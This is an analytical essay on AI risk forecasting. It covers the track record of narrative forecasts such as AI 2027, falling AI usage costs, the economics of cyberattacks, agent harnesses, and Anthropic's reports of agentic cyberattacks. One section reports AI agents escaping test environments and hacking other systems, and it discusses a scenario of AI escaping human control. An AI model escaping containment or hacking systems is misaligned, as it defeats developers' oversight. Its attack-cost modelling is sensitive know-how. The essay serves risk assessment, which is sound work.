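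### The case for preparing for extreme events

The strongest reason to spend effort on vivid catastrophes is that a rare event can account for most of the expected harm. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of harm | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small failures | Certain | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Extreme catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |

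In this example the catastrophe deserves more concern than all the small failures together, even though it has only a 0.5% chance of happening in the next 50 years. Over that time the small failures would kill 500,000 people, and the records would probably show no deaths from the catastrophe.

The conclusion holds even if the planners' estimate is fairly biased. If detail had inflated the estimate by a factor of 3.4, the gap between the two groups of forecasters in Istanbul, the expected deaths from the catastrophe would still be about 29,000 a year. But if the true chance were 1 in a million, the figure would fall to 1,000 and the small failures would matter more. Planners can't tell from experience whether the chance of an event that has never happened is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The calculation shows that an unlikely scenario may deserve the most attention, but whether a particular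 one does depends on a probability that planners have to estimate by judgement.

This argument also favours large harms, which need not be sudden or easy to picture. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would belong in the table's bottom row, because they think it could end in extinction. If the argument justifies work on engineered pandemics, it also justifies work on gradual catastrophes of the same size, unless those are less probable or harder to prevent.

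A second reason, which also supports developers' focus on permanent harm, is that safeguards against irreversible harm have to work the first time. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore want to prevent improbable, extreme events as well as deal with current harms, although people disagree about how to balance the two.

A slow catastrophe gives years of warning, but the warning helps only while people can still act on it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can prevent disempowerment only while they still have economic and political leverage, and they might lose it during a period of growth in which most of them feel well off. Waiting for clear evidence would then be risky in slow scenarios as well as sudden ones.

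The remaining reason is that detail itself can be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes long narrative forecasts, defends the method in an interview with Collier (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026). He argues that writing out every step sometimes shows that a future he had dismissed makes sense, and sometimes reveals "plot holes" he can't fix. A story also gives people who disagree a specific event to argue about, whereas terms such as "fast takeoff" can mean different things to each of them.

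Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, their account of AI progress, one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a situation, and comments from more than 100 readers.

A coherent story can feel more probable than it is, which is the conjunction fallacy again. Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims. A planner can keep most of the story's benefit by using it to find the steps and then estimating the probability of each one separately.

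### How two detailed forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored Kokotajlo's predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
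| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

These totals are sums of the yearly figures, because the post's own total row contains errors. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The evaluator spent only about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition.

The essay's predictions about tools were good. It predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer in "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model call on each other and check each other's work. This fairly describes many harnesses today. The essay also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what people would do next with the technology they already had, and that he was lucky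 to get the exact years right.

He underestimated adoption. In the essay, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He was right that the technology could do this, but he hadn't worked out that processing the images would cost a lot and bring in little revenue. He says he should have done more "napkin math".

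The essay's biggest error was about a diffuse harm. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to increase greatly and political groups to retreat into separate online worlds, each with its own technology. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the later scenario, also lists the propaganda among the essay's errors. This fits poorly with the view that people who write dramatic scenarios neglect gradual social harm, because here the writer overestimated it. However, Kokotajlo thinks the true effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The problems of attribution and measurement that Li and colleagues describe make it as hard to rule out a diffuse harm as to confirm one.

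*AI 2027* tells a more frightening story, in which AI automates AI research and, in one of two endings, escapes human control. But its account of 2025 and 2026 includes many enabling developments. The first useful agents are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but companies still fit them into their work. By early 2026 an open-weight model has caught up with the fictional leading company's previous model, so the complaint that scenarios omit such models doesn't apply to this one. In late 2026 the company releases a version of its best model that is easier to adapt and ten times cheaper, while slow procurement delays adoption at the US Department of Defense.

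In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the forecast for mid-2025 was 85% and the best actual score was 74.5%. The forecast was broadly right that agents would be costly and unreliable but that companies would still find uses for them.

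By August the estimated speed had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario's clearest failure was having China's government merge its AI companies in mid-2026, which hadn't happened. AI's speedup of AI research was also well behind schedule, partly because the forecasters had overestimated its starting level. This miss matters more than most because the scenario's catastrophe depends on automated research.

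These results show that a vivid scenario need not neglect enabling developments. Both narratives cover tools, revenue and adoption, and they were fairly accurate where they could extend a measured trend, as Albright found for forecasts from the 1960s. But a scenario can mention an enabling development without explaining how it affects the threat. In *AI 2027*, the ten-times-cheaper model changes the job market and convinces people that AI is important, but the passage doesn't discuss how many more attacks criminals could now afford.

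The forecasters graded their own record, and it is also much better evidence about progress than about catastrophe. The events that made the scenario controversial are set in 2027 and later. The forecasters wrote at the time that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026, and that the final stages could happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly than in the story. Their accurate forecast of 2025 revenue makes their predictions for the next year or two somewhat more credible, but it is weak evidence about whether an advanced AI would turn against its developers.

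### Agents that left their test environments

Part of the scenario in *AI 2027* has partly happened. In the scenario, a safety team finds in January 2027 that a new model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December when covering a Bloomberg report. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about security. It had the leading company protected against major criminal groups by mid-2026, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents.

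The incidents show that planners can no longer treat escape from a test environment as science fiction, but they don't show that an agent could survive on its own for long, or that it would want to. *AI 2027* also distinguishes ability from desire, describing a fictional model that can escape but has no known wish to. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction caused by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because such a system would face many physical limits. The incidents don't refute this, because breaking into another computer doesn't overcome those limits.

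Splitting a scenario into steps helps to work out how much the incidents should change an estimate. Suppose a planner had divided a takeover into five steps, including escape, and given each a 10% chance if the earlier ones had happened. The takeover would then have a probability of 1 in 100,000. If escape now looks almost certain to happen at some point, and the other four steps stay at 10%, the planner's estimate should rise tenfold to about 1 in 10,000, which is still very unlikely.

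## The falling cost of using AI

A price cut can raise the chance of an attack as much as an agent's escape from its test environment, but unlike news of an escape, it seldom gives planners an obvious reason to revise an estimate. Price is the easiest to measure of the enabling developments in the hospital example.

### How fast prices are falling

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the "price of thought", the lowest cost at which any AI model can reach a given score on a test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, based on three years of data from five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. For example, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell from about $0.30 a question in January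 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

The rate of decline depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached a given score. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The cost of matching a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. Costs can also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

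Other measurements show slower falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of achieving a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimated that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, while the average price buyers pay falls by only 17%. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that list prices per token (a short piece of text), adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Zhu could not establish any fall in the cost of a completed task, but the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so they can't refute Epoch's trend.

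The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Zhu's index follows the whole market, as a statistical office would need to. Epoch's method is more relevant to a threat model, because a criminal needs only the cheapest model that can do the job. But Epoch measured the cost of answering exam questions and solving puzzles, and an attack also involves false starts, checking and other work that exams don't include.

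The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of using different models for short hacking tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Each comparison uses the developers' advertised prices and covers only the tasks that both models solved every time.

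The cheapest model, V4-Pro, was less useful for a long attack. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking.

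### When an attack pays

Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability q and that success would be worth V to the attacker. For someone who wants money, the attempt is worth making if

qV > c, where c = computing + labour + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same condition with all costs combined, and defines q as the chance that the defence fails to block the attack.

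The labour an attack requires and the risk of punishment have protected many organisations that did little to protect themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that before AI, people had to carry out many steps of an attack, from choosing a target to moving through its network. Few attackers had the skills, partly because software companies pay well for them. Police could also identify some attackers from clues such as reused code and the hours they worked. Harnesses now reduce the labour, and open-weight models may reduce the risk of being caught because no provider sees the requests.

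In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar model for software flaws. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it. An attack on a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software. If a language model makes finding flaws cheap enough, obscure programs become worth attacking too.

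Carlini and colleagues also tested what a criminal could do with stolen files. They searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool found just over 300 for $1.50, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. At Epoch's average rate of decline, a $60 search would cost as little as the conventional tool after about 17 months, even if the model did not improve.

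The number of extra attacks that become worthwhile depends on how many targets there are at each value. An attacker considers only targets worth more than c/q. Target values are probably heavy-tailed, with a few enormous prizes and a great many small ones. A simple formula for such a spread is

N(V) = A / V^α

where N(V) is the number of targets worth more than V, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the number drops as the value rises. If cost falls by a factor F and q stays the same, the number of worthwhile targets rises by F^α. With α = 1, a tenfold fall in cost makes ten times as many targets worthwhile. With α = 0.5 the increase is about threefold, and with α = 1.5 it is about 32-fold.

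The right value of α for cybercrime is uncertain, and the formula may not hold for the smallest targets. *Failure got cheap*, an essay from August 2026, cites research which found that data breach sizes follow a log-normal distribution. That distribution is also heavy-tailed, but it has fewer very small values than the formula gives. If target values follow it too, each further fall in cost adds proportionally fewer new targets.

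### Why cost reductions combine

In an invented example, an attempt costs $15 in computing and $100 in skilled labour, has a 1% chance of success, and carries no expected penalty. The computing cost then falls to $0.28 and the labour cost to $1. The two computing figures are roughly the highest and lowest in AISI's comparisons, which came from different sets of tasks. The table assumes α = 1 and 1,000 worthwhile targets at the start.

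| What gets cheaper | Cost per attempt | Fall in cost | Smallest worthwhile target | Worthwhile targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $115.00 | none | $11,500 | 1,000 |
| Computing only | $100.28 | 1.15-fold | $10,028 | 1,150 |
| Labour only | $16.00 | 7.2-fold | $1,600 | 7,200 |
| Both | $1.28 | 90-fold | $128 | 90,000 |

Multiplying the separate effects of cheaper computing and cheaper labour gives a reduction of about 8-fold, far less than the actual 90-fold. Because the total is the sum of the two costs, it can't fall below whichever one stays high. Labour makes up 87% of the total at the start, so cheaper computing alone barely reduces it. Once labour has fallen to $1, computing makes up 94%, and the same cut in computing prices reduces the total 12.5-fold. Transatlantic freight had a similar cost structure before containers, when even a free ocean crossing would have saved less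 than a quarter of the bill.

Enabling developments can look much less dangerous when examined one at a time than they are together. An analyst who studied only the price of AI would report almost no effect, and would be right as long as labour stayed expensive. Another might study only harnesses and report a moderate effect. If a planner then dismissed the price trend as harmless, nobody would look at it again when a better harness made it important.

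The risk of being caught could hold attacks back. If the same calculation includes an expected penalty of $50 per attempt, cheaper computing and labour reduce the total cost only 3.2-fold, from $165 to $51.28, and the penalty makes up most of what remains.

Having ninety times as many targets also doesn't mean ninety times as much harm, because the new targets are small. With α = 1, the 89,000 new targets together are worth about as much as the original ones valued between $11,500 and $1 million. But victims can lose far more than an attacker gains. WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, collected about $250,000 but caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

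The model also fits criminals better than governments. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a state preparing to disrupt a financial system hardly cares about cost, and that such attackers account for the extreme cases. If so, lower prices would add many thefts from small firms but barely change the chance of a state attacking the services that many banks share. Someone who worries mainly about state sabotage can therefore defensibly give price less weight. This reasoning applies less to a small group that wants to cause destruction but has so far lacked the money or skill.

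*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found a similar difference between attackers in its simulations. It defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. The number of attempted attacks generally rose with AI, but it fell for the most capable class of spies using the best AI then available.

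### Tests at release and compute thresholds

A developer that tests a model before release sees only what the model does within the testing budget. If running the model later becomes cheaper, an attacker can afford many more attempts than the testers made.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing an attack each time it tries. A developer who tests it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. At $115 per attempt, an attacker with $10,000 can make about 87 attempts and has about an 8% chance of at least one success. At $1.28 per attempt, the same money pays for about 7,800 attempts, and at least one success is almost certain if the attempts are independent. The developer's test result would still be accurate, but it would no longer be a good reason to think the model is safe.

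Attackers and researchers can already run models on this scale. *Failure got cheap* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a search of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000, or about $20 each. A test with a handful of runs could easily have missed it. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each short hacking task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do.

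More attempts are useless if the model can't do one necessary step. *Failure got cheap* gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that failed in all 41 attempts to make a target computer run code of the attacker's choosing, while leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41. A model with a 7% success rate would still fail 41 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the essay overstates this result when it calls it a wall. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts could expect many successes at that rate.

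The problem is worse because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance. If Epoch's initial rate of 66% a quarter lasted for six months, the cost would fall almost ninefold. A developer that re-tests its models every six months, as Microsoft has promised to do, could miss most of that fall between tests.

Thresholds based on training compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's law, don't reflect changes in the cost of using a model. Training compute is fixed once training ends, whether an attempt with the finished model costs $15 or $0.28.

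Extra computing at run time can also partly replace extra training. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that when a model can solve a task by working longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks it could not have done before with any amount of run time. Lower prices therefore let more people use the full abilities of an existing model, but new kinds of ability still depend partly on training.

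Developers also need less training compute over time to match an older model, though estimates of how much less vary widely. In the forum discussion *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant translated some of the figures into a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost per year and thought those figures overstated progress. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations one year later and stay below California's threshold.

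A law can still reasonably use compute thresholds to decide which companies to watch, because developers can estimate training compute before a model exists and the largest training runs are a sensible place to look for new abilities. But the thresholds are a poor guide to when an existing ability has become cheap enough for widespread misuse.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Falling prices also help defenders, such as the hospital's security staff. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading models are also becoming much cheaper at any given level of performance. This is reassuring for defenders who can use the leading models, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that organisations with little money and old systems may be unable to use AI defences, and that some countries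 may be unable to obtain them.

As the cost of an attempt falls, defences have to block a larger share of attempts to keep attacks unprofitable. If a target is worth $5,000 and an attempt costs $115, the defence has to block more than 97.7% of attempts. At $1.28 per attempt, it has to block more than 99.97%. The attackers' success rate has to fall by the same factor as the cost, which is 90-fold in this example. Better detection alone may not be enough. Repairing flaws can do better, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists, however many attempts they can afford.

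The available experiments don't clearly show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defenders repaired 54.3% of the flaws, and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When a successful defence also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium, but 23 contests could easily be too few to detect a real advantage for either side.

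Some kinds of attack heavily favour the attacker. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in apparently helpful repairs to shared software. These attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defences detected only about 62% of the attempts. *Failure got cheap* compares the $20,000 OpenBSD search with the roughly $7 million of computing that OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident. This ratio of 350 to 1 is less useful because it compares finding a flaw in one system with reconstructing a break-in at another.

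Defenders also need time, which cheaper AI may not save. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) points out that attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to fix each flaw without interrupting services or breaking other software. In March 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw and repaired most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed in late July. Auditors had earlier told Equifax to keep a proper inventory of its systems and install repairs automatically. A cheaper tool might not have helped, because the company had the advice and the staff.

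The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is making attacks faster and larger in scale, but that its effect on their frequency is unknown, partly because better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more, but notes that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and lack standard ways to check them, while attackers can tolerate failures. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) linked in *The Epoch Brief* to an Epoch analysis that found cyber incidents flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. That counts against a sudden surge, though four months is a short time for criminals to change how they work. Under the model, any increase would be concentrated among small organisations that were not previously worth attacking, and many of those may never notice or report a break-in.

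## Software tools that turn a model into an agent

Cheaper computing makes little difference to attackers who still need skilled people to do most of the work. A language model by itself only produces text, but a harness, the software that turns that text into actions, can take over much of this work.

### How a harness works

Suppose the hospital's security staff want to know which of their servers still lack an important repair. A chatbot can tell them how to check. An agent can check for them by repeating these steps:

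1. The harness sends the model the task, a list of tools it can use, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, for example to run a command that lists the software on a server.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The harness sends the longer record to the model, which chooses the next step.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or money. The model can act only through the tools, and it chooses each step using the information in the record. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness has to drop or summarise part of the record.

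The loop also lets the model correct its mistakes, which matters most in long tasks. In a hypothetical 20-step task, the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If it can't see its errors, it completes the whole task 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. If the harness shows it each error and allows one more try, the same model gets each step right 99% of the time and completes the whole task 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first and that errors do no lasting damage, but an attacker who sets off an alarm may not get a second try.

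### What a test of the bare model misses

A developer who only asks a model questions and grades the answers measures none of this. Other people may also build a better harness after the test. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, therefore suggested adding a safety margin to test results. The margin would allow for improvements that the developer might make before its next round of tests, and for those that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly if they had stolen the model.

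An early attempt to measure such improvements came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed 16 techniques for improving a finished model. Some gave it tools or better prompts, some organised several copies of it or picked the best of many answers, and some trained it a little more on better data. To compare the gains, they converted each one into extra training:

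compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the computing needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Toolformer, for example, was a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. Learning to use the tools added only about 0.1% to the computing used to train Toolformer.

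Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, though one that relied on carefully cleaned data used about 10%. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At that price, a technique that used 1% as much would cost $500,000, and some used only 0.01%, which would cost $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a leading model.

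Some techniques needed no extra training but made the model much more expensive to run. One agent design produced a more than tenfold gain on a programming test but cost about 80 times as much to run. If running costs fall 13-fold a year, the average rate Epoch AI found, after about 20 months that agent would cost what the plain model cost at first. A harness that is too expensive for criminals when it appears can therefore become affordable without anyone improving it.

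Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one test also doesn't make a model as good overall as one with five times the training. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to do many of the things these techniques added from outside the model.

### One model with two scores

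Harnesses can still make a large difference to the best models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on them in two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long records.

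| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

With the adapted harness, Astra did better at low effort than at maximum effort with the standard one. It also cost less, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved in both setups. In terms of the hospital example, the adapted harness raised the chance of success per attempt and lowered the price of each attempt.

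Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still scored higher with the adapted harness than with the standard one, at 100% versus 70.3% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from the moves and a few short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

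OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra later confirmed that these settings matter. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied at the time that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use a standard setup for ranking models, but a threat model has to reflect what users will get, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

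Mixing the two kinds of score can mislead in the other direction. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% without naming the harness for either, so a reader could attribute the whole 92-point increase to the new model. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so about 55 points came with the new model and the other 37 with the harness. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is wrong in the opposite way, since the older model scored only 38.3% on the public games with much the same settings.

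### When more machinery stops helping

The most careful comparison so far found that more elaborate harnesses do not keep making models more capable, although the results above might suggest they would. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave AI models tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a dataset. They changed one part of the harness at a time and kept the model, hardware and time limit the same.

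In the simplest version of the harness, the model read a description of the data and wrote a complete program. If the program crashed, the model received the error message and a prompt to fix the code. In the next version, the model could open the files, run code and fix errors as it worked. This basic coding environment produced by far the largest improvement in the study, and even a weaker model benefited.

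Nothing they added after that gave a statistically significant gain. They tried four rules for deciding which earlier solution to improve next. The largest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points in the ranking against human competitors, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +6.6. A single long session, in which the model decided for itself what to try, won medals more often than any of the four. Adding more agents to that session didn't help either, as these results for the open-weight model GLM 5.2 show:

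| Arrangement | Medals won (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) |
| One agent with helpers | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) |
| Three agents in parallel | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) |
| Three agents that could message each other | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) |

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses built for machine learning or research. With GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in 62.5% of a larger set of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. Their explanation is that developers now train models to plan, run and correct their own work, so a harness that imposes these steps adds little. With the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses did slightly better on average than the single session, though the intervals around their medal rates overlapped.

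The lack of a significant gain doesn't rule out a useful improvement, because some of the intervals are wide enough to include one. An attacker running many agents at once would also lose less by choosing badly among their attempts than the model did on these tasks. The model had to choose which of its solutions to submit without seeing the hidden scores, and it didn't always pick the best one. Someone trying to break into a network usually finds out whether an attempt worked.

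An elaborate harness may be worth using just to save money. The single session sent its entire record so far back to the model at every step, which brought the estimated bill for GLM 5.2 to $12.12 a run. A harness that started fresh sessions during the run cost $1.95. The difference hardly mattered in this study, because renting the hardware for a day cost between $24 and $85. The saving could matter more to someone running thousands of cheap attempts.

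Most of these findings can be explained by whether the harness gave the model access or a procedure. However good its training, a model can't run code or recall its earlier reasoning unless the harness makes that possible. But a model can learn a procedure, such as when to abandon a failing idea, and then it no longer needs a harness to enforce it. The coding environment and the memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 provided access, while the search rules and teams of agents mostly provided procedures.

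The distinction has exceptions. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one designed for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent had added instructions and controls for organising its work, but no extra information about the rules of the games, yet it scored higher even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting a simple script, rather than the model, decide when to restart a game closed about 34–60% of the gap. The general agent already had the relevant instruction but didn't reliably follow it. Another small change, encouraging the agent to stop and report difficulties, raised scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Both agents were strong coding agents with access to files and tools, so procedure still mattered in unfamiliar games. However, the better results used more computing, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of the extra work.

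Small advantages can also add up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 contest. It used a compressed open-source model on one graphics processor, without internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which it could consult after its working record filled up. Frieder credits the result to many choices about design, computing and training rather than to any single component. An analyst who removed these parts one at a time might find that most had little effect, even if removing them all would lower the score.

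### Harnesses that strong models build for weak ones

Building a good harness used to take a skilled programmer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong model could build one for a weaker model. The tasks were questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The strong model received 195 questions with answers, wrote a harness, tested it on the weaker model and revised it. The researchers then tried the finished harness on about 3,900 questions, without changing it further or retraining the weaker model.

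The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 91%. Every strong model and setting tested produced some improvement, and strong models that spent more effort on reasoning built better harnesses. The harnesses worked mainly by sorting questions into types, moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code and enforcing the right format for answers. Making the weaker model think for longer contributed less.

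In one of the four sets of questions, the harnesses exploited patterns regular enough to solve with rules, so the score there reflects the strong model's programming more than the weaker model's ability. Questions about what one person thinks another believes remained difficult when they involved several layers of belief.

If the result extends to other work, a criminal could pay for a strong model once to write the harness, then use it with a cheap model. A developer that tested the cheap model alone would underestimate what it could do with the harness. This seems most plausible for repetitive tasks such as sorting stolen files, where the same patterns recur and someone can supply examples with correct answers. It seems less plausible for work on an unfamiliar hospital network, which is much less regular. Qian and colleagues also found that the stronger of the two models they tried to help,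 Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less, which fits the finding that elaborate harnesses do little for the strongest models.

Planners can therefore misjudge risk by ignoring harnesses or by assuming every new one increases it. For a strong model, a test with a coding environment, good memory and a realistic budget should capture most of what a better harness could add, at least in work resembling the Kaggle tasks. Tests of a weak model also need to include specialised harnesses. Few developers' frameworks commit to accounting for either.

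### Agents in real attacks

Attackers already use harnesses. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group was using AI agents to carry out much of an attack autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Publicly available tools now provide much of the necessary harness.

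In most of the cyberattacks Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work rather than only answering questions. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic judges that several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one campaign, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

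These attackers didn't need Anthropic's strongest models. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the company found no cyberattacks that used the more capable Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. Some attackers used stolen access keys, so the keys' owners paid for the computing. Cost estimates that assume attackers pay the list price will be too high for such attacks.

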